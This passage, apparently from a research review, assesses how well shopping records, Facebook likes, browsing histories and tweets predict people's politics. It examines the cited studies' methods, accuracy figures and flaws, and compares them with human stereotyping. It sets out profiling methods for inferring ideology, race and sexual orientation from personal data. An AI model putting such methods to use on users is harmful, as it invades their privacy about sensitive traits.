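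Since the researchers picked these items out of thousands, chance may account for some of their strength. Suppose that 8,000 items had nothing to do with politics and that half the population said yes to each. In a sample of 4,864 people, the highest-scoring item would still reach almost 53% by chance. Chance would have a smaller effect on rarer purchases, but the weakest brands on the lists, at 52.8%, are not far above what it could produce. The result for Arby's is safer because it was among the ten most telling brands in all three years and pointed to conservatives each time.

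### How many lattes make a good guess

A short calculation shows how far thousands of cues could go if each were as good as the latte and none repeated another. Give each person a point for every cue they show. With *n* cues, the average liberal scores 0.16*n* and the average conservative 0.09*n*, so the gap between the averages is 0.07*n*. People on the same side also differ by chance. The standard deviation, a measure of that spread, is about 0.33 for one cue. If the cues are independent, the spread grows only with the square root of *n*, so the gap soon outgrows it:

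gap in standard deviations = 0.07*n* / (0.329√*n*) = 0.213√*n*

With many cues the two sets of scores form bell curves, and the best cut-off lies halfway between the averages. This gives

accuracy ≈ Φ(0.213√*n* / 2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. The formula is slightly off for a single latte, giving 54.2% instead of 53.5%, because one yes-or-no answer doesn't form a bell curve. For larger numbers it is a good guide. About 24 independent cues give 70%, 95 give 85% and 200 give 93%. With 7,000, the guesser would practically never be wrong.

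In practice, about 7,000 items predicted political identity with an accuracy in the low 70s. Reaching 72% would take only about 30 independent items as informative as lattes, and reaching the 87% accuracy for race would take about 112.

Shopping clues to political identity clearly overlap. Four of the ten products that best predicted it in 2009 were a fishing rod, lures or hooks, a reel and other fishing equipment, which together show little more than that a person fishes. Guesses from products alone or brands alone were also about as good as guesses from both.

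Most items are also weaker clues to political identity than the latte. In 2009, only six of thousands of brands reached the latte's 53.5%: Starbucks, Ikea, Cool Whip, Arby's, Bush's Best beans and Chevrolet.

The third possibility is that 3,400 training cases were too few. A program needs many examples to learn that a certain canned vegetable is two points more popular on one side, and with too few it can mistake noise for signal. This may have happened with television, magazines and films. In 2009, television shows alone identified ideology 71% of the time, better than all three combined. Bertrand and Kamenica explain that adding weaker items can make their program worse. The result for race came from even fewer people, but it shows only that a small sample is enough when the cues are strong.

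### Thirty million payment cards

*Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) had far more training cases, drawn from the records of a payment card company that handles about a fifth of American consumption. Donations made with more than 30 million of its cards revealed a position on a controversial social issue, such as gun control or LGBTQ rights. Conway and Boxell sorted the causes into two opposing clusters, based on which ones the same people tended to support, and dropped the 0.7% of donors who gave to both. The label is therefore the side a person's donations supported in social controversies, which is close to ideology but is neither a self-description nor a party affiliation.

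The program's inputs for each card were whether the cardholder had ever used the card at each of 1,000 merchants, characteristics of the cardholder's home county and, for some cards, demographic details from credit reports. Conway and Boxell excluded the donations they had used to assign the labels. They trained the program on 70% of the cards and tested it on the rest.

| What the program knew | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
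|---|---|---|
| Everything | 82.4% | 0.910 |
| Merchants only | 81.7% | 0.904 |
| Home county only | 66.0% | 0.722 |
| Credit-report demographics only | 52.5% | 0.546 |

The 82.4% from the card data is about ten points above Bertrand and Kamenica's result, which fits the idea that they had too few training cases. But the two tests differ in other ways that favor the card data. People who donate to causes are probably more committed than people who merely call themselves liberal or conservative, so their habits may be easier to tell apart. The card records also span years.

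Many of the predictive merchants are not lifestyle markers. Of the ten most influential predictors, two describe the county, and five are payments to a New York newspaper, political organizations, a pro-gun membership group, religious organizations and a reproductive healthcare charity. Only the other three, restaurants, sporting goods stores and theatrical producers, are lifestyle markers. Bookshops, a Texas steakhouse chain, golf courses and parking meters rank lower. Conway and Boxell do not report a score for lifestyle merchants alone, so the 82.4% is best read as what a full payment history reveals about a donor.

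Conway and Boxell had no political labels for people who never donated, so they tested the program's guesses about them indirectly, by tracking their spending when a company took a public stance. They divided non-donors into ten groups by predicted side. In the month of a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about, the group most likely to agree raised its spending at the company by about 9%, compared with its spending elsewhere, and the group most likely to disagree cut it by about 6%. The groups in between fell in the predicted order. The guesses evidently reflected real differences among non-donors, but averages over so many cards can't show how often the program was right about one person.

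Smaller amounts of payment data reveal much less. Stobaugh and Murthy (2023), in *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, studied Venmo, an American payment app that makes transactions public unless the user changes a setting. Users attach a note to each payment, and the most common note length is one character. The researchers recruited 1,221 Republicans through an online survey service, but only 218 had more than five public payments, so they trained their program on 218 users from each party. It guessed party correctly 63% of the time, with a margin of error of four to five points. They do not describe testing it on a separate hold-out sample, so its true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

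The same kind of program guessed gender with 91% accuracy, though it used a far larger collection of payments. High-heel and lipstick emoji were good clues to gender, but taco and pizza emoji were little help in guessing politics.

### Brands that change sides

A brand's political reputation can change after a program has learned it. In *Polarized America*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2023) tracked 307 brands on Twitter from early 2016 to the end of 2018. They scored each brand by comparing how often its followers also followed the Democratic or Republican party account with how often that would happen by chance. A brand whose followers also followed the Democrats at 1.5 times the chance rate and the Republicans at half the chance rate would count as 75% Democratic.

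Schoenmueller and colleagues then tracked 176,386 users who followed the same party throughout. In the two years after Donald Trump's election, Democrats on average started following about five Democratic-leaning brands and two Republican-leaning ones, while Republicans started following nearly three of each. The researchers suggest that liberals felt their identity was threatened and bought, or at least followed, brands that affirmed it.

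The change is statistically clear but very small. Counting both the jump at the election and the steady trend, the average score of the brands Democrats followed rose by about half a point on a 100-point scale over two years, relative to the brands Republicans followed. In a representative survey by the polling firm YouGov, in which people stated their party, the comparable jump was 0.08 to 0.25 points, depending on whether the question was about considering, buying, owning or recommending a brand. Changes this small would hardly help anyone guess a person's politics, and they don't contradict the flat trend that Bertrand and Kamenica found up to 2009.

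The followings of individual brands shifted more. Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, gained a more Democratic following after it attacked Trump in December 2017, while Boeing's became more Republican after the company supported Trump in a tweet. Among 101 brands that took political action, only those that acted against Trump gained significantly more Democratic followings. Companies choose when to act, so the researchers treat this as a correlation.

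Spending records give a better idea of the size of the effect. Conway and Boxell examined 116 corporate stances and estimated that, in the month after a highly publicized one, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The difference faded but remained a year later. Most stances got far less attention, and the median one reached only about 3% of consumers. If the response is proportional to awareness, as the researchers assume, that implies a change of only one or two percent on either side.

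### Books that sell together

Online shops also record which products the same customers buy. In *Millions of online book co-purchases reveal partisan differences* (2017), Shi, Shi and colleagues used these records to connect political books with science books. Their network came from more than 25 million co-purchases and nearly 1.5 million books at Amazon and Barnes & Noble, according to the University of Chicago's *Book purchases of liberals and conservatives reveal partisan division*. Buyers of liberal and conservative books were both interested in science, but liberals leaned toward basic science and conservatives toward applied science. Shi and colleagues also found that conservative books sold alongside a narrower set of titles at the edges of each discipline. Which science books someone buys may therefore reveal more about their politics than whether they buy any.

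Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra (2022), in *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization*, extended the method to all of Amazon, using 82.5 million reviews from 1996 to 2014. They started with 1,116 books known to be liberal or conservative and trained a program to spread those labels through a network of products, reviewers and purchases. If people who buy a conservative politician's book also buy military history, and readers of military history review camouflage gear, the program can infer that camouflage leans conservative. Cultural products such as books were four times as polarized as any other kind.

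The first version of the program correctly classified 99% of the political books held back for testing, but it also classed every other product on Amazon as liberal or conservative, because those were the only labels it had learned. The researchers then added thousands of non-political examples over five rounds of checking. Accuracy on the test products fell to 86.5%, but the program now classed 88.6% of unlabeled products as non-political, which is far more believable.

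Guesses about people have the same problem. Bertrand and Kamenica left out moderates, and Schoenmueller and colleagues left out the 24% of users who followed both parties. In Gallup's 2025 figures, 63% of American adults call themselves liberal or conservative. A program that is right about 72% of that group is right about only 45% of all adults, because it assigns every moderate to a side.

The Amazon labels also describe products, not customers. A fishing guide may be labeled as leaning conservative because the few buyers who also buy political books choose conservative ones. Most of its buyers may never buy a political book.

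### Why a county is not a customer

Some of the best-known facts about shopping and politics also describe groups, and they can exaggerate the differences between individual people. Stobaugh and Murthy report that in 2012 Barack Obama won 77% of the counties that had a Whole Foods, an upmarket grocer, but only 29% of those with a Cracker Barrel. In Bertrand and Kamenica's 2001 survey, however, the shares of liberals and conservatives who ate at Cracker Barrel differed by only about seven percentage points.

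Counting counties exaggerates the difference because a narrow win counts as much as a landslide. Suppose Obama took 55% of the vote in each Whole Foods county he won and 45% in each one he lost, and all the counties had the same number of voters. Then only 52.7% of voters in those counties chose him. Grocers also choose their locations, so one that opens in big cities will be in Democratic counties whatever its customers' politics.

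The customers can even lean the other way. Here are two invented counties with one chain:

| | Residents | Liberal residents | Customers | Liberal customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| County B | 100 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 40 | 18 |

Only 45% of the chain's customers are liberal, compared with 50% of residents, and in each county the customers are less liberal than their neighbors. A map would still mark the chain as liberal, because it is three times as popular in the liberal county. Inferring individuals' politics from a pattern across places is known as the *ecological fallacy*. A related problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Ruch and colleagues suspected this was the case for the Black entertainers on Facebook.

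Supermarket scanners don't record shoppers' politics, so Schoenmueller and colleagues used sales of 27,043 brands in 27,502 stores and inferred each brand's politics from the 2016 vote in the counties where it sold. For the 281 brands that were also in the Twitter data, the county-based and Twitter-based measures had a correlation of only 0.35, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

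One study concluded that purchases polarized after the 2016 presidential election, but the evidence is thin. It predicted that monthly sales of Democratic-leaning brands would jump by 3,048 units in a store where 70% had voted for Hillary Clinton and by 1,496 where 30% had. However, the same statistical model includes an opposing monthly trend that would cancel this difference in a little over four months. The jump in the average Democratic lean of everything a store sold differed between two such stores by about 0.004 of a percentage point.

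Where someone lives is useful evidence about their politics because it sets the base rate. But when a shop predicts politics because of the county it is in, treating the shop and the address as separate evidence counts the county twice. In Conway and Boxell's card data, adding the county and credit-report details to the list of merchants raised accuracy by less than one point, since where people spend money already reveals much about where they live.

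## Models trained on likes, browsing and posts

Outsiders rarely see people's payment records, but they can see much of what people do online. In 2013, Facebook users' Likes were public by default, showing which pages for singers, restaurants, brands and causes they had endorsed. Researchers used this kind of data to train *supervised classifiers*, programs that learn to sort people into groups from examples whose group is already known. The purchase studies used the same method. Likes and posts have an advantage over shopping lists because researchers can remove the openly political items and test how well the rest predict politics.

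### How likes become a guess

The best-known example is Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They had data on 58,466 Americans who had volunteered their profiles and test scores through a Facebook app called myPersonality. The method had four steps:

1. They built a table with one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 pages, and entered 1 where the person had liked the page and 0 elsewhere. People had 170 Likes on average, so about 99.7% of the cells held a 0.
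2. They compressed the table with *singular-value decomposition*, which finds groups of pages that the same people tend to like. Each person's thousands of columns became 100 scores, called components.
3. They fitted a regression to the people whose answer they knew. For a yes-or-no trait such as being liberal, it has the form: log-odds = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀, where the Cs are the person's component scores and the βs are weights learned from the labelled people.
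4. They split the labelled people into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

Suppose three people like a fishing page and a hunting page, and two others like a poetry page and a museum page. The table has four columns but only two patterns, outdoors and culture, so the compression replaces the four columns with two scores. A newcomer who likes only the hunting page gets half the outdoors score of someone who likes both outdoor pages. If the labelled people with high outdoors scores are mostly conservative, the regression will also shift its prediction for the newcomer towards "conservative".

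Compression also helps when few people have labels. Only 9,752 volunteers had a usable political label, far fewer than the number of pages, so a regression on the raw columns would have run the same risk of fitting chance patterns as in the shopping survey. The components drew on data from all 58,466 people, whether or not they had stated their politics.

### What the 85% measured

| Attribute | Source of the label | AUC |
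|---|---|---|
| African American or white | profile picture, judged by eye | 0.95 |
| Man or woman | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual man | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.88 |
| Liberal or conservative | Facebook profile | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 |
| Lesbian or heterosexual woman | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.75 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | online survey | 0.60 |

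Smoking, drinking, drug use and relationship status fell between 0.65 and 0.73. As with purchases, race and sex were easier to guess than politics.

Kosinski and colleagues tested their model on people whose profiles said "liberal" or "conservative", and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.85. If the scores form bell curves, that corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 77%. The result became famous as "85% accuracy" at telling Democrats from Republicans, and the paper itself says the model does so in 85% of cases, although the profile labels recorded ideology rather than party.

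The study's other famous finding is that liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, alongside "Thunderstorms", "Science" and the satirical show *The Colbert Report*. This is weak evidence that trivial tastes reveal deep traits, though people often cite it as proof. Only 1,350 volunteers had taken the intelligence test, and the average page had about 180 fans among all 58,466 people in the data, or about four among those 1,350. Curly Fries may have been much more popular than average, but any list of the most predictive pages out of 55,814 will contain some that got there by chance. The overall prediction of intelligence is more solid, because the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39 among people the model had not trained on.

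The better evidence that ordinary tastes carry information comes from the predictions of sexual orientation. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model must have relied mostly on popular pages that are only mildly informative, such as Britney Spears. The study gives no such figure for politics. The data included Barack Obama's page, and the study doesn't show what the score of 0.85 would be without pages like it.

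### One political like against many varied ones

A Danish study gives some idea of how well Likes on political pages alone can predict voting intention. In 2017 Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues linked a survey of 3,050 people to the Likes they had given to posts by Danish parties and politicians over two years. Of those surveyed, 1,216 shared a Facebook identity, and 659 of these had liked at least one such post and intended to vote for one of the nine parties in parliament. The task was to predict which party each person said they would vote for, and random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

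| What the program knew | Right party | Right side (left or right) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 survey answers on background, values and issues | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| The latest political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, people with seven or more | 70.8% | 96% |

Adding the survey answers to the full record of political likes raised the first figure to 62.0%, a gain within the margin of error.

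Kristensen and colleagues note that a user's latest like alone predicts left or right with an AUC of 0.80, close to the 0.85 that Kosinski and colleagues got from what they describe as hundreds of varied Likes, though the median volunteer in that American study had 68. The studies used different labels in different countries, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a handful of political pages could account for most of the American result.

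The comparison with survey answers is uncertain because the two models may have been tested on different groups. The survey model's margin of error, 2.9 points, implies a test on about 1,050 people instead of 659. The larger group would include people who never like a politician's post, and their votes may be harder to guess.

Liking a party leader's post is close to declaring one's politics, so the Danish result isn't about lifestyle. It also applies only to the 23% of Danes who had liked a post by a party or politician over two years. The program has no data on everyone else, so predictions about them would have to rely entirely on lifestyle cues.

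### Two studies of lifestyle pages

Two studies with overlapping authorship tested what remains when the political pages are gone, and at first sight they disagree.

Praet, Van Aelst and Martens (2018) reported in *I like, therefore I am* that left-wing voters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, often liked environmental organisations and alternative rock, while right-wing voters liked Flemish nationalist content and techno. A fuller follow-up study in 2021 used Likes and survey answers from more than 6,500 people, who placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and rated how likely they were to vote for each of seven parties. The full set of Likes predicted both left-right position and party preference better than the survey answers did. Likes without the political pages predicted less well than the full set but still better than the survey answers, and adding these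 non-political Likes to the survey answers improved the predictions.

That survey was fairly easy to beat because its predictions used age, sex, education, media habits and interest in the news, but no questions on issues such as immigration or tax. The "non-political" pages excluded politicians and parties but still included left-leaning news outlets and charities for human rights and the climate, which were the strongest predictors of being on the left. Liking the left-leaning newspaper *De Morgen* raised a person's odds of being on the left by almost 40%, and liking Amnesty International raised them by almost 20%. The strongest predictors of being on the right were pages with Flemish nationalist content and memes.

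Actual lifestyle pages mattered much less. Liking Bob Dylan raised the odds of being on the left by 8%, Tom Waits by 7% and the film *The Hunger Games* by 6%. AC/DC raised the odds of being on the right by 5%, and *Scarface* by 4%. Starting from even odds, one *De Morgen* takes the probability to 58% and one Bob Dylan takes it to 52%. It would take about fourteen pages as strong as Dylan's, all pointing the same way, to reach 75%. (The weights already allow for overlap between pages, so they can be multiplied.)

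The second study, *What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2021), linked the Facebook Likes of 1,230 Americans to a survey from the 2016 election in which they described their own ideology. The researchers kept the 5,155 pages that at least 30 respondents had liked, and two coders sorted them into categories. For each page they calculated *Cramér's V*, a measure of how much the ideological mix of the page's fans differs from that of everyone else. It is 0 when the mix is the same, and it reaches 1 only if everyone or no one in each ideological group liked the page, for example if every liberal liked it and nobody else did.

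| Category | Average V |
|---|---|
| Politics | 0.22 |
| Partisan news | 0.18 |
| Other hard news | 0.15 |
| Charities and civic groups | 0.12 |
| TV shows | 0.07 |
| Music | 0.06 |
| Sports | 0.05 |
| Food and drink | 0.04 |
| Cars and transport | 0.04 |

The lowest scores in the table could be due to chance. About 1,030 respondents placed themselves on the ideology scale, and with that many people in three ideological groups, a page with no connection to politics would score about 0.04 by chance. The typical food page therefore shows no political lean that this sample could detect. The latte shares from the 2014 survey would give a V of about 0.09 among these respondents, the same as Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream brand that openly campaigns for progressive causes. This makes the latte one of the better food clues. The most divisive food page that Praet and colleagues single out is Chick-fil-A,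 at 0.17. The owner's opposition to same-sex marriage set off a boycott and a counter-boycott of the chicken chain in 2012.

V's own weakness is that it depends on how popular a page is. A page with only 30 fans, all of them liberal, would score about 0.21, no higher than the average political page. A small page can therefore look fairly mixed even when it is an excellent clue to its fans' politics.

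The researchers also compared how liberals' and conservatives' Likes were distributed from left-leaning to right-leaning pages. The two distributions overlapped by 15% for political pages and 75% for lifestyle pages. The lowest possible error is half the overlap, so if the distributions describe single Likes, one political Like could identify a person's side up to 92.5% of the time and one lifestyle Like up to 62.5%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated each page's lean from the same people whose Likes they then compared. The lifestyle group also included charities and opinion leaders, so Likes for restaurants and shops alone would be less accurate.

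### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. The Flemish study combined everything a person had liked, while the American one examined pages one at a time and never tried to guess anyone's politics from the whole set. Pages that are nearly useless individually can add up, as the latte calculation showed, so a useful guess about a person's politics is possible even if each page shows only "limited polarisation".

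The studies also used different definitions of political content. The American study treated news as a separate category and found it strongly divided. The Flemish "non-political" model included newspapers and campaigning charities, which were its strongest predictors. When the Flemish researchers tested categories separately, using 100 random pages from each, political pages were the most predictive, followed by civil society and news. Films, sports and travel were the least predictive, much as in the American ranking. The Flemish researchers' 2018 working paper also found that television shows and sports drew the most politically mixed fans.

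In Flanders, arts and culture pages were strong clues to ideology, but their American counterparts averaged only 0.07. The measure may explain part of the gap, since arts pages tend to have small audiences, but differences between the countries may also matter. Two studies with different methods aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

In the American data, respondents who followed political news closely tended to like lifestyle pages with more one-sided audiences, as did older and more educated respondents. This suggests that lifestyle cues work best for these groups. Praet and colleagues expect the divide to be even smaller in the general population, which cares less about politics than their sample did.

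### Browsing histories

People choose their Likes partly for an audience. A browsing history is more private and much larger, so it might reveal more. Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, tested this on 1,003 Germans who let a market research firm record their browsing for three months in 2019, about 19 million page visits in all. They tried to predict 15 survey answers on matters such as immigration, climate change, the European Union and trust in the police, rather than party, ideology or vote.

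The researchers dropped visits shorter than a minute and sorted the remaining websites into some thirty categories, such as shopping, news, travel, gambling and dating. They then tested how well programs could predict each of the 15 answers from the number of visits to each category. The best program made statistically reliable predictions for only two, interest in politics (a correlation of 0.15 between predicted and actual answers) and support for a democratic system (0.13). A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. The result for democracy was no longer statistically reliable under a stricter version of the test, and interest in politics doesn't show which side someone is on. For many of the answers, the programs did worse than guessing the average. Age and gender were much easier to predict from the same data.

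Kirkizh and colleagues show that knowing *how much* someone shops, travels or reads the news reveals very little about their political views. They conclude more broadly that browsing data offer limited scope for extracting sensitive political information, but their design supports only the narrower finding. They sorted websites into categories, which grouped left-wing newspapers with right-wing ones and angling shops with bookshops. As with coffee orders, such grouping can hide political differences, so a program that saw the individual sites, with enough people to learn from, might have done better.

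### Tweets with the politics taken out

Of these kinds of data, text is the closest to what an AI assistant receives. In *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, Kurnaz and Hale (2022) labelled the political leanings of British Twitter users with results from voting-advice websites, which ask about policies and report which parties best fit the answers. Some people had posted their results on Twitter before the 2015 and 2017 elections. The researchers called a user right-leaning if the Conservatives matched better than Labour, and left-leaning if Labour matched better. The labels measure policy views, so they may differ from how people voted.

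The sample had 1,760 users, of whom 1,396 leaned left. To keep the groups equal, the researchers used all 364 right-leaning users and a random 364 from the left. They deleted every tweet containing any of 433 political words, then found 150 topics in the rest with a program that groups words appearing together. They trained classifiers on how much each user wrote about each topic.

| What the program saw | F1 on people held out |
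|---|---|
| Political tweets | 0.81 |
| Accounts the user followed | 0.78 |
| Non-political tweets and accounts followed | 0.78 |
| Non-political tweets | 0.70 |

Chance is about 0.5. Each score comes from whichever of five algorithms did best on the test users, so it is slightly inflated. When the program classified only users it was more confident about, its F1 on non-political tweets rose to 0.90, but it left 56% of users unclassified. A stricter setting gave a perfect score but left 97% unclassified, so that score is based on only about four of the roughly 146 test users.

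Kurnaz and Hale found that eight of the 150 topics in the supposedly non-political tweets were political, including Brexit and Scottish independence. They argue that this share is too small to explain the result, and that a classifier trained on political tweets did no better than chance on the non-political ones. Neither argument is conclusive. A classifier gives more weight to informative topics, so a few can matter a lot, and the failed transfer shows only that the two sets of tweets differ in vocabulary. Some topics outside the eight were also political. The topic most typical of the left featured food banks, poverty, wages and austerity, so it is at best a cue from opinions rather than lifestyle. Differences on lifestyle topics were slight. Gardening leaned left and Premier League football leaned right, but for most topics the margin of error included zero difference.

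The accounts people followed were clearer clues. Of the ten most influential, eight were political or close to it, such as the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn. The other two gave the study its title. Among right-leaning users, 35% followed Jeremy Clarkson, former presenter of the car show *Top Gear*, compared with 15% of left-leaning users. For Charlie Brooker, creator of the dystopian series *Black Mirror*, the figures were 8% and 30%. Either account alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 60%, well above the latte's 53.5%. But both men are also known for their opinions, so following them may reflect a user's views as much as a taste in television.

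### Who ends up with a label

Supervised classifiers are trained on people whose politics are known, and such people are atypical. In the first Flemish survey, 524 of about 4,500 respondents agreed to share their Likes. Most of the others in the sample came through newspaper websites, where readers who shared their Likes could have a program guess their politics. That offer was likely to attract people who care about politics. In the American study, 45% of the respondents with a Facebook account were included in the data. The British users had all chosen to publish their political match.

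Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, trained the same kind of classifier separately on three groups of Americans, using all their tweets, including political ones, and tested it on other members of the same group. It correctly identified the party of 91% of politicians and 84% of users who named a party or ideology in their profile. Accuracy was 68% for the third group, the "politically modest", who sometimes mentioned politics but did not advertise a side. Paid readers judged the party of each user in this group from up to ten tweets, and the researchers kept only users on whom at least three of five readers agreed. Of the 262 users kept, 157 were judged to be Democrats, so always guessing "Democrat" would have been right 60% of the time.

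Classifiers trained on one group also did poorly on others. One trained on politicians scored 72% on the users with a declared side, and one trained on the modest users scored 54% on politicians, which is about chance. Cohen and Ruths describe these results as worse than random guessing. Their figures don't support that, but the drop in accuracy is large. The words that reveal a politician's party are evidently different from those that reveal an ordinary user's.

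Even the modest users were far from typical. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and could reliably label only about 3% of them. They assumed that most of the others never posted anything political. A lifestyle marker would be the only evidence of these people's politics, and Cohen and Ruths considered it virtually impossible to label them well from their posts. Researchers can ask them directly in a survey, as the Danish and American researchers did, but only if they agree to answer and to hand over their data.

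## How well people guess politics from food and habits

People pick up their ideas about what liberals and conservatives eat from friends, television and campaign ads. Their accuracy is a baseline for software that guesses people's politics. Their mistakes matter too, because language models learn from what people write and may repeat them.

### Trump fridges and Biden fridges

About a week before the 2020 presidential election, The New York Times published a quiz in which readers looked at pictures of refrigerators and guessed whether each household planned to vote for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Readers made millions of guesses. To collect the pictures, the Times worked with Lucid, an online survey platform, to ask a sample of Americans whom they planned to vote for and whether they would photograph the inside of their refrigerator. The survey ran on mobile phones from 25 to 30 September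 and received 1,010 responses, and hundreds of people sent a picture. The Times kept pictures that Trump and Biden voters had taken themselves and agreed to have published. It excluded households whose voters disagreed, along with images that were very dark, blurry or already on the internet, and showed readers a balanced selection of the rest.

Because the selection was balanced, the share of correct guesses is a balanced accuracy. *Even Our Refrigerators Are Polarized?* (2020), a post on the health-policy blog ConscienHealth, reports 53% after more than two million guesses. The Texas television station KCEN (2020) reported 52%. At 53%, readers said "Trump" only six percentage points more often about a Trump fridge than about a Biden fridge. Bertrand and Kamenica's program did slightly better, at 54.6%, from a single answer about Starbucks, but it was guessing ideology and had learned from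 real data how the habit was related to it.

The low average hides how strongly readers agreed about some of the pictures, as KCEN's figures show.

| Refrigerator | Household's candidate | Readers who guessed right |
|---|---|---|
| Party-size bucket of Kentucky Fried Chicken | Trump | 87% |
| Case of Mountain Dew | Trump | 86% |
| Three clean, tidy fridges | Biden | 89%, 85% and 84% |
| Two fridges with Chobani yogurt | Trump | 12% each |
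| Dirty shelves and uncovered leftovers | Biden | 12% |

If readers had been guessing blindly, close to 50% of them would have been right about each fridge. They evidently shared an idea of what each side's kitchen looks like, and when that idea misled them, they were wrong almost as unanimously as they were right about other fridges. Polling more readers would not have helped, because averaging cancels errors that people make independently, and these readers were making the same error.

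Some food stereotypes about voters have a basis in fact. The market research firm MRI-Simmons found that Biden voters were more likely than the average adult to have Grey Poupon mustard or Minute Maid orange juice at home, and Trump voters more likely to have Ken's salad dressing or Pace picante sauce. Chobani leans Democratic, according to brand research by Schoenmueller and colleagues cited by ConscienHealth. A reader who saw the yogurt and guessed "Biden" was using a sound cue, but plenty of Trump voters eat Chobani too.

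Other clues had more to do with money and housekeeping. The comedian Justin McElroy, whom the Times invited to play, thought prepackaged muffins suggested a Trump voter, but the fridge belonged to a Biden household. He was right that expensive yogurt in another fridge meant a Democrat. Refinery29's *Can You Guess Someone's Politics By What's In Their Fridge?* called the exercise classist. The results give that complaint some support, since readers assumed a dirty fridge belonged to a Trump voter, and empty or nearly empty fridges divided about evenly between the candidates.

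The quiz measures the skill of Times readers who chose to play while logged in. It shows that untrained people learn very little about someone's politics from seeing a lot of their food. It can't show how much political information a refrigerator holds, because a program that had learned the brands from thousands of labelled kitchens might do better with the same photographs.

### What an Italian menu suggests

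In *What your menu choice says about your politics*, the political scientists Scaduto and Negri describe an experiment with 1,100 Italians that, unlike the fridge quiz, let people decline to guess. Respondents imagined choosing among five equally priced set menus in a restaurant. The researchers then picked one of the menus at random and told them that the person at the next table had ordered it. Respondents could guess that person's ideology and party, but only 56% did. The other 44% answered that knowing what someone eats isn't enough.

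| Menu | Dishes | What the guessers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | farro and quinoa salad, tofu, kale | strongly left; the Greens-Left Alliance |
| Ethnic | noodles in broth, moussaka, frijoles with guacamole | left; the Democratic Party |
| Basic | pasta with tomato sauce, flounder, salad | weakly centrist; the Democratic Party |
| Traditional | pasta with pesto, eggplant parmigiana, chicory with fava beans | no particular side |
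| Meat | charcuterie, sausage, potatoes with bacon | centre-right |

Because respondents were assigned menus at random, the menus caused the differences between these guesses. The tofu and quinoa probably suggested the left because of their reputation. The lack of meat alone did not, since the traditional menu is also meatless and respondents didn't associate it with any politics. Many respondents explained their guess by a character trait that would lead someone to both the meal and the vote. One thought that vegans do token things "just to give themselves an attitude", and another that meat eaters enjoy life.

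Scaduto and Negri's experiment supports the claim that people infer political leanings from consumption, but not their stronger conclusion that these leanings can be inferred. The diner whose politics participants guessed was fictional, so no guess could be right or wrong. Scaduto and Negri also cite 2015 work in which Italians' consumption predicted their vote better than social class did, but that doesn't establish that the experiment's five menus are good clues to someone's politics.

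Even a stereotype that is right in direction can produce mostly wrong guesses in a country with many parties. Suppose that 5% of diners vote for the small Greens-Left Alliance and that they are five times as likely as other diners to order the vegan menu. Only about 21% of the people who order it would then be Greens-Left voters. Guessing that these diners are on the left would be safer than guessing a specific party.

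Respondents were more than 20% less willing to have a coffee and talk about politics with the diner when they expected the diner to support a different party from their own. The menu was random but the expected party was the respondent's own guess, so part of this gap may exist because sociable people assume that a stranger agrees with them. The published article, *Food for (political) thought* (Scaduto and Negri, 2024), also reports that willingness to guess at all varied with people's ideology, exposure to news and cultural consumption.

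### Stereotypes and projection

In the review mentioned earlier, Scaduto distinguishes the ways people infer someone's politics from their tastes. In *stereotyping*, people apply a belief about a group, such as that vegans are left-wing. In *projection*, they assume that someone who is like them in one respect is like them in others. For example, a conservative who loves lattes may assume that a stranger who orders one is also conservative, even though the stereotype is that latte drinkers are liberal. In *counter-projection*, people assume that someone whose tastes differ from theirs also has different politics.

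People who share a stereotype give the same answer whatever their own politics, whereas projection splits their answers along political lines. The 84% to 89% agreement among readers on some fridges therefore suggests stereotyping. Projection is harder to detect, and Scaduto found that few researchers look for it. Of the 53 studies in the review, which date from 2009 to early 2024, 85% refer to stereotyping and 15% to projection.

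About four-fifths of these studies found clear evidence that people link political and non-political traits, and only two found none. Scaduto warns that studies finding no link are less likely to get published, so the true proportion may be lower. Only about a fifth of the studies cover lifestyle, and most of the rest deal with traits like race, religion or personality. Most of the studies (72%) took place in the United States.

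People can still rely heavily on lifestyle when they guess someone's politics. In an American study by Deichert, which Scaduto describes, people thought veganism was more typical of Democrats than atheism was, and that liking *Duck Dynasty*, a reality show about a family in the duck-hunting business, was more typical of Republicans than being an evangelical Christian. But in several experiments, participants also learned where a person stood on political issues, and the person's non-political traits then had less influence or none. People seem to rely on tastes when they lack better information.

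Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys, and Scaduto notes that people may make these inferences because a researcher has asked them to. In the Italian study, many respondents declined to guess once they had the option, which gives this concern some support.

### Beliefs checked against behaviour

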